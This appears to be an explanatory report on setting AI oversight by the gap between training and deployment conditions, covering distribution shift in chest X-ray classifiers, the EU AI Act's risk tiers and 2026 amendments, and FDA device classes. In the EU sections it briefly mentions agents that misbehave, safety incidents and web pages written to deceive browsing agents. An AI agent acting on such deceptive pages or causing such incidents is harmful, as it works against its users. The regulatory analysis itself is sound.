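# Setting the level of AI oversight by how far deployment goes beyond training

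## What does it mean for a deployment to go beyond an AI system's training?

Risk tiering sorts AI systems into classes and assigns oversight duties to each class, such as testing, record-keeping or outside review. Regulators do this because they cannot examine every system with equal care. They could sort systems by field of use (medicine, hiring, credit) or by the harm an error could do. A less familiar option is to sort them by how far the conditions in which they work differ from those their developers trained and tested them on. A system that learns from examples has evidence behind it only for cases that resemble those examples or its tests, and people routinely use such systems on cases that do not.

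### One classifier, two hospitals

Developers might train a program to read chest X-rays using a hundred thousand films from one hospital, each with a label such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". They adjust the program until its answers match the labels, then test it on some films they held back. A second hospital then buys the program, but this hospital has different scanners, older and sicker patients, and its own way of writing reports.

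*Training coverage* is the range of conditions and inputs in the data a system learned from, which in this case is one hospital's machines, patients and reporting habits. *Test coverage* is the range in which someone has measured the system's performance. The *coverage gap* is how far the conditions of use fall outside training coverage.

In the example, training and test coverage are nearly the same because the held-back films came from the same hospital. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes how developers usually split a single pool of data into training and test sets, and warns that scores on that pool often misrepresent performance after deployment. The pools also tend to be narrow. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) reports that most of the large public collections of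 chest X-rays each come from a single hospital or health system. One of the best known comes from a Boston hospital and over-represents intensive-care patients. Most of the collections also lack any record of exposure settings or image processing, so even a careful buyer may not be able to find out what the training data covered.

Test coverage can also be wider than training coverage. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two classifiers on films from one hospital, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, then tested them there and at three others, Stanford Hospital and two in Hanoi. Outsiders often know only where a developer tested a system, but a gap measured from test coverage differs from one measured from training coverage and should be labelled separately. Lin, Guo and colleagues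 (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that a performance claim covers only the users, environments and conditions measured, and that anything wider needs further evidence.

A coverage gap is a difference in conditions, and the results of that four-hospital test show that it doesn't always make performance worse. At Stanford, one of the classifiers still ranked films well. Its average AUROC (the chance that a film with a given finding scores higher than a film without it) was 0.824, against 0.857 at NIH. But the cut-off score for flagging a film, which had been set at NIH, failed badly for some findings. It caught 42.4 percent of edema cases (fluid in the lungs) at NIH and 0.8 percent at Stanford. In Hanoi the ranking improved, from 0.829 to 0.893 on the findings the sites shared, probably because the Hanoi labels were cleaner.

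### Three forms of distribution shift

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the statistical pattern of the training data and that of the data the program receives in use. If X is the film and Y is the correct answer, training gives the program an estimate of P(Y|X), the probability of each answer given the film. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) and *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) both classify shifts by which part of the statistical pattern changes.

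In **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the probability of each answer for a given input, P(Y|X), stays the same. The second hospital's patients are older, so its films show more enlarged hearts and old scars, but the correct answer for any given film is the same at both hospitals. A model can detect such differences even when people overlook them. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network to identify which hospital system a film came from, and it was correct for 99.95 percent of the NIH films.

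**Changed frequency of outcomes.** P(Y) changes while P(X|Y), the look of each disease, holds. This is label shift, or prevalence shift. Pneumonia looks the same on film, but more of the patients have it. In the data that Zech and colleagues used, 1.2 percent of NIH films carried a pneumonia label, against 34.2 percent at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Suppose a program catches 80 percent of pneumonias and wrongly flags 10 percent of clear films at both places. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a flagged patient has pneumonia is

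(0.80 × 0.012) / (0.80 × 0.012 + 0.10 × 0.988) ≈ 9 percent

at the NIH rate, and about 81 percent at the Mount Sinai rate. The program has not changed at all, and yet a doctor ought to treat its flag quite differently.

In **concept shift**, or concept drift, the relation between inputs and outcomes, P(Y|X), changes while the distribution of inputs, P(X), stays the same. Imagine that radiologists at the first hospital write "pneumonia" only when fairly sure, and those at the second write it whenever they cannot rule it out. The same film could then have a different correct label at each hospital. A similar difference explains part of the Mount Sinai figure, since the labelling software there counted a film as positive whenever the radiologist had raised pneumonia as a possibility. Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*,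 looked at NIH films that other teams had relabelled and found very poor agreement on pneumonia, with an F1 score (where 100 percent is a perfect match) as low as 10 percent. They suggest reading a program's output as "NIH pneumonia" instead of pneumonia as such.

The relation between films and correct answers can change while the films still look familiar, because the definition, the threshold or the underlying disease has changed. COVID-19 had no diagnosis code of its own in the international classification until April 2020, as Butler and colleagues note, and hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. Two identical films, one from March and one from May, could therefore have different correct answers. Software that compares incoming films with the training films would not detect the change. Detecting it requires the true diagnoses, which Dolin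 and colleagues stress are slow and expensive to collect after deployment.

Coverage gaps and distribution shifts are different, though they can occur together. If pneumonia rises from 1 film in 100 to 34 in 100, the distribution shifts, but the program may not receive any new kinds of film. Sending children's films to a program trained only on adults' films both widens the coverage gap and shifts the distribution. When only the relation changes, the inputs stay within training coverage, but the conditions of use, such as the reporting rule, fall outside it. Coverage gaps are harder to reason about in advance because, as Castro and colleagues point out, nothing guarantees performance on kinds of variation that the training data lack.

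Moves between hospitals usually involve several kinds of change at once. The Stanford films differed from the NIH films on every count. Where records existed, the median patient age was 62 at Stanford and 48 at NIH. Edema appeared in about 17 percent of the Stanford films and 2 percent of the NIH films. Panels of radiologists labelled the Stanford films, while the NIH labels came from software that mined written reports. A new scanner is also hard to classify. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) treats it as a change in inputs, but the emergency department at Mount Sinai stored its films with the colours inverted. Air appeared white on those films, so a white patch meant the reverse of what it meant on a film from the wards.

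The right remedy depends on how deployment differs from training. Recalibrating a program's outputs can correct for a change in how common a disease is, but it can make things worse if the real cause is a change in the images. In a fictional example from Butler and colleagues, a sepsis model fails at a second hospital that uses different monitors. Investigators reweight the data to match the new patients, but this doesn't help because the measurements needed calibrating.

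### Open and closed environments

Both settings so far have been hospitals, where the input is always a film and the list of findings is fixed. An *open environment* is a setting where nobody can list or bound the possible inputs, actors and events in advance.

A warehouse robot carries bins along marked lanes. Its operator knows the floor plan, the shelf types and the shift roster, and keeps visitors out, so the operator can list nearly everything the robot may meet. A delivery robot carries parcels along public pavements, where it may meet prams, dogs, roadworks, a street parade, or a teenager who hangs a coat over its camera. Its developers cannot list everything it may meet, even if they add to the list every week.

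*Open-environment Machine Learning* (Zhou, 2022) lists four things that stay constant in a closed environment: the set of possible answers, the features the system measures, the distribution of the data and the goal. Zhou gives the example of a model that monitors a forest for disease, where the first three can change. A pest new to the region may appear, sensors may stop working as their batteries run out, and a model trained on summer data has to work in winter. Zhou argues that simulating such changes beforehand and training on them works only if someone already knows, or can estimate, what will change and how.

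Systems without AI also face this difficulty. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the uncertainty of an open context from the uncertainty that learned components add. Any automated vehicle faces the first kind, even if engineers wrote every rule by hand, and developers can reduce it but never remove it.

Openness also comes in degrees, and a closed setting, like the warehouse above, stays closed only as long as its operator keeps it that way. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) lists warehouses, homes and offices among the places where a designer cannot supply precise safety rules in advance. It gives the example of a wet-floor sign, which a robot should read as a warning about the surrounding area.

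A coverage gap is the difference between a setting and one system's training data, while openness is a property of the setting, whatever system works there. The X-ray program faced a large gap in a fairly closed setting. A delivery robot trained for years on the streets of one town works in an open setting but may face only a small gap on most days. Nobody can guarantee that the gap will stay small, because an open setting can always produce something new.

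### Openness, autonomy, severity and domain

Discussions of risk often conflate four properties: how open the environment is, how much the system does without a person, how bad an error would be, and the application domain (the field or purpose of use). These are easy to confuse because they tend to change together in practice, but each can change while the other three stay the same.

- *Openness.* A parcel robot moves at walking pace inside a fenced depot, among staff. The company then sends it out onto the pavement. It has the same job and the same independence, and a bump does the same bruise. Only the range of things it may meet has grown.
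- *Autonomy.* *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, describes a triage aid for emergency departments that suggests diagnoses and tests and leaves the decision to a clinician. A version that acted on its own suggestions would serve the same patients in the same department, with the same harm from an uncorrected mistake.
- *Severity of harm.* A warehouse robot carries boxes of paper on Monday and drums of acid on Tuesday, along the same lane and with the same software.
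- *Application domain.* A program scores applicants from a fixed form, and a person signs off each result. A bank uses it for loans and an employer for job interviews. The form is equally closed, the sign-off is the same, and losing the loan may hurt about as much as losing the interview.

Coverage is another property that can vary independently of severity. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) treats the strength of the evidence for an inference and the consequences of relying on it as separate questions. A system can do grave harm in the rare case where it errs even if it is well supported, or negligible harm even if it is poorly supported.

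### Where coverage can enter a rule

A *risk tier* is a class of systems subject to a fixed set of oversight duties. Suppose a country has two tiers. The lower tier requires a short public notice, and the upper tier requires an outside audit, logs and a human reviewer. The *tier criterion* is the fact that decides which tier a system enters. Once a system enters the upper tier, all of that tier's duties apply. Other facts cannot change a system's tier, however much they matter to the work that follows.

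A rule can therefore take account of coverage in four places, and a scheme that mentions training data may use any of them. The X-ray program shows how they differ.

| Place in the rule | What a rule for the X-ray program might require | What happens as the gap widens |
|---|---|---|
| Tier criterion | A program that reads films from scanners or patients absent from its training data enters the upper tier | The system changes tier and owes a different set of duties |
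| Requirement within a tier | Every diagnostic program is in the upper tier, and its maker must show that the data suit the hospital's patients | The tier stays the same, but the duty becomes harder to meet |
| Reassessment trigger | If the hospital replaces its scanners, the maker must submit the program for assessment again | The earlier assessment no longer suffices |
| Operating limit | The program may read only adult films from listed scanners, and must pass the rest to a radiologist | The system must stop or hand over |

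Some engineers and legal scholars support the last two. Nolte and colleagues argue that a new evaluation must be done when field evidence contradicts a design assumption and shows that developers underestimated the risk, and that in severe cases the fleet should be taken out of service. Mukundan and colleagues would have regulators permit reliance only within the scope that the evidence supports, which amounts to an operating limit. In rules for automated vehicles, such a set of conditions is called the operational design domain.

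We apply this fourfold test to every scheme below by imagining two systems that are alike in purpose, autonomy and possible harm, one operating well within its training coverage and the other far outside it. If the scheme puts them in different tiers, coverage is a tier criterion. If it puts them in the same tier, coverage may still matter through a duty, a trigger or a limit. A single scheme may use several of these or none.

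## What decides the risk tier under the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024, and its parts start to apply on different dates. In most cases a system's tier depends on its intended purpose. The *provider*, the firm that develops a system and sells it under its own name, compares that purpose with lists in the Act, and duties apply if it matches. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system. Whether a system's data suits the place where it is used also matters, but nearly always as a duty that follows from the tier.

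### From banned practices to ordinary software

A provider starts with Article 5, which bans some practices outright. These include scoring citizens on their social behaviour, building face databases by indiscriminate scraping, and predicting from profiling alone that someone will commit a crime. Some of the bans depend on the setting. Software that infers emotions from faces is illegal in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and high-risk elsewhere. Live face recognition by police falls under the ban only in publicly accessible places, because of concern about surveillance rather than about open environments. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, explains how to apply the tiers in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The guidelines justify strict treatment of remote face recognition on the grounds that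 it discourages free expression and assembly, and that inaccurate matching produces biased results.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for that purpose. It also covers systems whose design, training or capabilities make such output a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", if the provider has not built adequate safeguards. European lawmakers can therefore base a risk tier on what a system will do in practice, whatever its maker intends, although here they have done so for one kind of output and not for reliability.

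If no ban applies, the system may still be high-risk because of the product it belongs to. Article 6(1) covers products, and safety components of products, that fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices. The product law must also require an outside body to assess the product. The chest X-ray program would normally qualify, since EU device law requires outside assessment of most diagnostic software. It is equally high-risk at the hospital whose films trained it and at a hospital with different scanners.

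The European Parliament and Council narrowed the term "safety component" in 2026. A component now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Tools that merely add convenience or improve performance are excluded, unless a malfunction would endanger health and safety. The definition depends on how bad a failure would be, not how probable it is, and a coverage gap mostly affects the probability.

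Article 6(2) classifies a system as high-risk based on its intended use. Only the specific uses listed in Annex III count, such as scoring a person's credit or ranking job applicants. They fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. According to the European Commission, "the only relevant determinant" is whether the system's intended purpose includes a listed use. Adding a human reviewer doesn't affect the classification at this step, because it doesn't change the system's purpose or area.

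Article 6(3) then lets some of these systems out. A provider may treat an Annex III system as not high-risk if it meets any one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as removing duplicate documents.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects departures from past patterns of decision, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
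- It prepares material for an assessment, for example by indexing files.

A system cannot be exempt if it profiles people, meaning that it evaluates personal aspects such as work performance or reliability. Providers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify for an exemption. They must write down their reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The record that the European Commission describes covers the system's purpose, why it would otherwise be high-risk, the exemption condition the provider claims, and why the system does not profile people, but it has no entry for training data. The Commission adds that there is no separate check of whether the system poses a significant risk.

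Exempting a tool because of its intended task can go wrong when the coverage gap is large. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of examples for hiring and work, exempts a tool that extracts information from CVs and stores it in a database for recruiters to search, on the grounds that it has no material effect on anyone's recruitment. This is true if the tool reads the CVs correctly. But if its developers trained it on Dutch CVs and an employer runs it on Romanian ones, it may fail to recognise an engineer's degree, and a recruiter who searches for engineers will then never find that person. The condition for the exemption concerns the task the provider has in mind, which is the same in both countries, although a regulator could object that the draft guidelines tell providers to read the exemptions narrowly, and only where the system does not materially influence a decision.

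Article 50 sets transparency duties for some systems that are neither banned nor high-risk, and these duties can also apply to high-risk systems. A chatbot's provider must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, and makers of image and text generators must mark the output as artificial. For all other AI systems, which are the majority, the Act requires little beyond supporting staff's knowledge of AI, though providers may sign up to voluntary codes.

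### The eleven criteria for changing the list

The Commission can add uses to Annex III without new legislation. *Article 7* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the eleven criteria the Commission must weigh when judging whether a use is as risky as those already listed.

| Art. 7(2) | What the Commission weighs | Could a coverage gap count? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Intended purpose, with its context and conditions of use | Only as far as the provider's own description goes |
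| (b) | How widely people use the system or are likely to | No |
| (c) | Nature and amount of data the system processes and uses, especially sensitive personal data | Hardly; the stress falls on sensitivity |
| (d) | Autonomy, and a person's chance to override | No |
| (e) | Harm so far, or significant concern that harm is likely | Yes, given failures or documented reports |
| (f) | Possible extent of the harm, including to one group in particular | Only if the gap falls on that group |
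| (g) | How far people depend on the outcome and cannot opt out | No |
| (h) | Imbalance of power, or vulnerability | No |
| (i) | How easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome | No |
| (j) | Size and likelihood of the benefits | No |
| (k) | Redress and prevention under existing EU law | Only if another law already controls the gap |

The criteria include autonomy and reversibility, and they specify that harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easy to reverse. They do not include distance from training data or openness of the environment. Criterion (e), which covers harm and concern about harm, is the best way to bring in either factor. If recruitment tools kept failing on foreign applicants, complaints to national authorities would be evidence under (e). But the Commission could use that evidence whether the cause was a gap in the training data, bad design or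 careless staff.

A twelfth criterion about coverage would fit badly in Article 7, because the article deals with whole categories of use, such as ranking job applicants, while a coverage gap belongs to a particular tool in a particular country. The Commission could not raise one ranking tool's tier without raising the tier of every tool with the same use. It can also add uses only within the eight areas. An agent that shops, books and fills in forms across the web belongs to none of them, so the Commission could not list it however unpredictable the web turned out to be.

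The European Commission must also consider a system's autonomy when deciding whether a use belongs on the high-risk list. Once a use is listed, the Commission explains, a provider cannot leave the high-risk tier just by requiring a human in the loop. Human involvement then affects the tier only as evidence that an exemption applies.

### Whether intended purpose can bring coverage in

Article 3(12) defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use" given in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. A maker of essay-marking software might write that the tool is for essays in Spanish by native speakers aged 16 to 18. That condition is part of the intended purpose and also happens to describe the training data, so the risk classification seems to depend partly on what the training data covers.

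How far deployment goes beyond training does not affect the risk tier, because the Act compares a system's purpose with a list, not with its training data. Annex III lists the evaluation of learning outcomes, which includes marking essays whether or not the pupils are native speakers. A provider that trained its tool on essays from one town can declare it for use across the whole Union and stay in the same tier as a competitor that trained on essays from every member state. Conditions of use can affect the tier under the Article 6(3) exemptions, but there the European Commission looks at what task the system performs and how much a person contributes.

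The definition does matter for coverage in a different way, because the Act measures its data duties against the intended purpose. A narrower description makes those duties easier to meet. The intended purpose also determines what counts as misuse, since the European Commission treats "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as, by definition, use outside that purpose. Providers of high-risk systems must plan for such misuse in their risk management, but it does not ordinarily put a system in the high-risk tier.

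### Duties, limits and reassessment

Article 10 contains the Act's clearest rules on data coverage. Training, validation and test data for a high-risk system must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose, and the provider must identify gaps in them. Article 10(4) also requires the data to reflect the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which the provider intends the system to work. For the X-ray program, this would include the scanners, patients and reporting habits of the hospitals it is meant for.

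Providers have an incentive to match their data to the setting where a system is meant to be used. Under the wording in force since July 2026, given in the European Commission's *Article 42*, a system is presumed to meet the relevant requirements of Article 10(4) if its provider trained *and* tested it on data reflecting that setting. Testing an old model on films from a new hospital would not trigger the presumption, because the model would not have been trained on data reflecting that hospital. The provider might still satisfy Article 10(4), but it would have to show how. The presumption covers only Article 10(4), so accuracy, for example, must still be proved separately.

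Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, particularly those caused by interaction with people and other systems. Of all the high-risk duties, this one applies most directly to open environments. The requirement is the same for a system on a public street as for one in a locked room, but it is harder to meet on the street.

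The instructions for use can set an operating limit. Article 13 requires the provider to state the tested level of accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce it and, where appropriate, what input the system needs and what data was used to develop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow those instructions, supply relevant and representative input where it controls the input, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk. So if the instructions limit the system to X-rays of adults, a hospital breaks the law by using it on X-rays of children. But the provider writes the limit, and has a reason to write it loosely if it wants a large market.

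A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the duties above, before it goes on sale. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. Article 3(23) defines this as a change to the system after it goes on sale that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Retraining the X-ray program on new films would probably count if the provider had not planned for it. Replacing the hospital's scanners probably would not, because the definition requires a change to the system and the software would stay the same.

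It is less clear whether moving to a new country requires a new assessment. Suppose a provider's documents name only France and it starts selling in Poland. The context of use has changed on paper, so one could fairly argue that the intended purpose has changed too and that a new assessment is due. If the documents named the whole Union from the start, the move changes nothing on paper and doesn't trigger a new assessment, even though the coverage gap is the same.

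Article 27 requires deployers that are public bodies, and certain private deployers such as lenders that score credit, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most Annex III systems. They must describe who is likely to be affected and update the assessment if the facts change during use. If the population a job centre serves changes, the centre could therefore have to update its assessment, but the tool's risk tier would stay the same and its provider would not have to repeat anything. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is taking comments on a template for these assessments until January 2027.

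### The 2026 amendments

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amending regulation enters into force |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on sexual images; marking duty for content generators on sale before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses (previously 2 August 2026) |
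| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for Annex I products (previously 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

A provider that lawfully put one unit of a high-risk system on the EU market before the relevant date may keep selling the same type and model after that date without the new duties, as long as it doesn't change the design significantly. A recruitment tool first sold in the Netherlands in November 2027 could then reach Romanian employers in 2029 without ever having to meet Article 10(4), at least if its documents covered both countries from the beginning. Because the exemption depends on the design staying the same, it can still apply when the conditions of use change completely.

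The amendments also move some duties into sector laws. Machinery moves to the part of Annex I where the AI Act mostly does not apply directly, and the Commission must write equivalent duties into the machinery rules by August 2028. Aviation rule-makers must take the high-risk requirements into account in more of their acts than before. For products still directly subject to the Act, the Commission may lift duties that a sector law already covers equally well. None of these changes makes coverage a criterion for the risk tier, though they could change which legal text contains the coverage duty.

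A new Annex XIV lists codes for the outside bodies that assess high-risk systems. One code covers emerging technologies "including Agentic AI", and another covers systems that learn from their environment. The codes describe what an assessor is competent to examine, so an agent does not become high-risk just because one of them covers it.

### Broad tools and combined agents

Intended purpose is easy to identify for a credit-scoring program but much harder for an assistant that will attempt whatever its user types. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, if a provider presents a system as useful across a general range of contexts and does not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses and the system is high-risk. This applies particularly where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable from the system's capabilities. Excluding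 hiring in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's advertising shows the tool ranking job applicants.

Under the draft, foreseeable use therefore affects classification, but only where the provider has been vague or inconsistent. A provider that clearly excludes high-risk uses in all its materials keeps the lower tier. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) puts more weight on the customer. On its reading, the person who chooses the specific use of a tool such as ChatGPT defines its intended purpose, and may take on a provider's obligations if that use is high-risk. Both readings can be right about different cases. Under Article 25(1), a deployer becomes a provider if it changes the purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, in a way that makes the system high-risk.

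Under its draft, the European Commission would classify an agent made of several parts as a whole. For example, one agent might collect profiles of candidates, another summarize them, and another send invitations. If their joint output materially influences who gets an interview, together they form one high-risk system, and no part is exempt because it performs only a procedural task. Components that are genuinely separable and do not shape the decision are excluded. The linked actions must still serve an intended high-risk purpose, so a chain of fifty agents operating freely on the internet without such a purpose would not be high-risk.

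The European Commission's summary page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, still describes these guidelines as a draft awaiting formal adoption after a consultation that ran to 23 July 2026. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded gives the end of 2026 as the planned adoption date, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. Even the final text will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

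### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for *general-purpose AI models*, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which other firms build systems on. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, the law regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. All providers of these models must draw up technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of their training content, with some exemptions for open-source releases. Providers of models with *systemic risk* must also evaluate them, reduce large-scale risks, secure them and report serious incidents.

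A model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes this once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A common estimate for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to about 9 × 10^24, just under the line. One with 120 billion parameters and the very same tokens comes to about 1.08 × 10^25, and its provider must notify the Commission. The training coverage of the two is identical. A provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below it.

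When the Commission designates a model as having systemic risk, it uses the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the quality or size of the data set, the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks, the tools it has access to, and its number of users. Access to tools is closer to openness than anything in Article 7, since a model that can operate a browser will encounter a wider range of inputs than one that cannot. A larger data set counts towards systemic risk because it tends to make a model more capable, whereas under a rule based on how well training covers deployment, a wider range of data would normally be a reason for less scrutiny.

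The EU currently uses this scheme to deal with agents that misbehave. Uuk summarises reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent safety incidents, including how many there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies changed their risk assessment afterwards. The European Parliament and Council also gave the Commission's AI Office sole charge of most systems built by the same provider as their underlying model. National authorities generally still oversee agents that one firm builds on another's model.

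### A CV tool abroad and an agent on the web

A firm trains a CV-ranking tool only on Dutch applications and sells it in the Netherlands and Romania. The tool is not banned and is not an Annex I product, but ranking applicants is on the Annex III list, and no exemption applies because the tool evaluates people. It is therefore high-risk in both countries, although the lack of Romanian data gives the provider more work. The provider can probably rely on the Article 42 presumption in the Netherlands but not in Romania, where it will have to collect new data, show that the old data are adequate, or limit the tool to Dutch applications in its instructions.

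A general agent that browses the open web for consumers, comparing prices and booking travel, is not high-risk if its provider clearly excludes every Annex III use in all its materials. This is true even though the agent acts with little supervision and meets pages nobody has tested it on, some of them written to deceive it. Article 50 may require the agent to disclose that it is a machine, and the maker of its underlying model may have systemic-risk duties. But Articles 10(4) and 15, which deal with fit to the setting and with resilience, do not apply to the agent.

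The two systems differ in autonomy and purpose as well as in coverage, so this comparison alone cannot show which difference determines the risk tier. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives a clearer comparison. A recruitment agency's tool that searches social media and professional sites for candidates is high-risk, while a company's tool that scans online platforms and social media for comments about it as an employer is not. Both tools work with the varied content of the open web, but their tiers differ because only the first selects people for jobs.

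### Purpose as a basis for classifying agents

Legal scholars objected to this approach before agents were common. In *Taking AI risks seriously*, Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2023) argue that the Act's categories depend statically on broad fields of application, so they may misjudge the size of a risk. They think the problem is worst for general-purpose AI, whose uses are varied and hard to predict. They would apply the categories to specific scenarios, using an assessment borrowed from climate research that considers the hazard, who is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are and what responses are available. The argument applies even more strongly to agents, because an agent can work across several fields in one afternoon. Coverage is not one of their factors, but it could be added to the assessment of a scenario, which isn't possible when the category depends only on the field of application.

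Hacker, Engel and Mauer (2023) take nearly the opposite view in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models*, arguing that the law should concentrate on concrete high-risk applications. An earlier draft of the Act would have treated general-purpose systems as high-risk if anyone could use them for a high-risk purpose. They pointed out that this would cover practically every large model and require developers to analyse risks for uses nobody had in mind. The Commission's draft rule on broadly marketed tools brings back a milder version of this problem, since a provider has to exclude high-risk uses convincingly or accept the high-risk tier.

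The practical argument for basing the tier on purpose is that a provider can know the purpose before deployment. As the European Commission explains, the provider must classify a system before putting it on the market, possibly before anyone has used it. A coverage gap depends partly on where customers install the system, which the provider may not know at that point. The argument works well for the CV tool, because anyone who reads the brochure can work out the tier, and firms and courts value that certainty. But the argument is incomplete, because Article 10(4) already requires the provider to compare its data with the intended setting before sale. The provider could in principle use the same comparison to find a tier, although it could not measure the gap in advance for uses it never declared.

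Agents are mostly used for purposes their providers did not declare. The provider describes the system before deployment, but the user's instruction sets the purpose of each run. Suppose a company tells a web agent to rank forty job applicants. On DLA Piper's reading, the company may now be the provider of a high-risk system, and so responsible for whether training data it has never seen suit its applicants. Under the 2026 amendments, the original provider must normally give the new provider documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But this duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A careful agent developer will have specified this to stay out of the high-risk tier, and can then lawfully withhold the information needed to judge how well the training data cover the new use.

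## What decides the level of FDA review for medical software?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US agency that regulates medicines and medical devices, decides how closely to review software mainly from its intended use and the associated risk. The EU takes a similar approach. But a device's class also depends on how much regulators already know about that type of device, so a lack of knowledge can put a product in a higher class. How much they know about the hospital that installs it does not affect the class.

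### Classes, intended use and predicates

Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. Labels, advertisements and other statements by the maker are evidence of that intent. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a Washington think tank, notes that the FDA does not typically regulate AI for administrative tasks such as scheduling or billing.

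Devices then fall into three classes. Class I contains low-risk products such as elastic bandages, most of which reach the market without any FDA review. Class II contains moderate-risk products, whose makers must meet *special controls*, which are rules for one type of device, and must usually file a 510(k) notice before sale. Class III contains the highest-risk products, such as implanted pacemakers. Their makers normally need premarket approval, which requires proof that the device itself is safe and effective.

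The legal test for Class III has two parts. The device must support life, play a major role in preventing impairment of health, or present a potentially unreasonable risk of illness or injury. There must also be too little information to conclude that general and special controls would make it reasonably safe and effective. A type of device can therefore move down a class as evidence accumulates, even though it could still cause equally serious harm.

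In a 510(k) review, FDA compares a new device with a *predicate*, a similar device already lawfully on the market. FDA first checks that both have the same intended use, then looks at technical differences, such as a new algorithm. These are acceptable if they raise no different questions of safety or effectiveness and the maker's data show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. More than 96 percent of AI-enabled devices reach the market this way, according to American Hospital Association figures reported by 24x7 Magazine.

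A new device without a suitable predicate automatically starts in Class III, even if it could cause only mild harm. Its maker can then request a *De Novo* classification, and FDA moves the device to Class I or II if controls are enough. In 2018 FDA did this for ContaCT, a Viz.ai program that looks for blocked arteries in brain scans and alerts a specialist. The decision created a Class II device type for radiological triage and notification software, and makers of similar software could then cite ContaCT as their predicate.

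This means novelty helps decide the tier, at least for a time, but novelty here is measured against other products, not against training data. The first program for some rare disease starts in Class III even if its training images come from every hospital in the country. By the time a tenth program for detecting collapsed lungs is submitted, it has nine possible predicates, even if its maker trained it only on data from one unusual hospital.

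Coverage can affect the class in one other way, through the patients a maker names. Suppose a company has clearance for a program that reads adults' scans and now wants to market it for newborns. FDA may decide that this is a new intended use, in which case the adult program cannot serve as a predicate. But the decision depends on what the company declares. If the first label had said "patients of all ages", the company would have had to defend that claim with data, and it could later have sold the program to a children's hospital without raising a question of class.

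### The international software matrix

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators that includes FDA, published a scheme specifically for software in *Software as a Medical Device* (2014). It covers software that is a device by itself, such as a phone app that analyses heart rhythms, but not the software inside a pacemaker. Two facts decide which of four categories the software falls into, with IV the highest.

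| State of the healthcare situation | Treats or diagnoses | Drives clinical management | Informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

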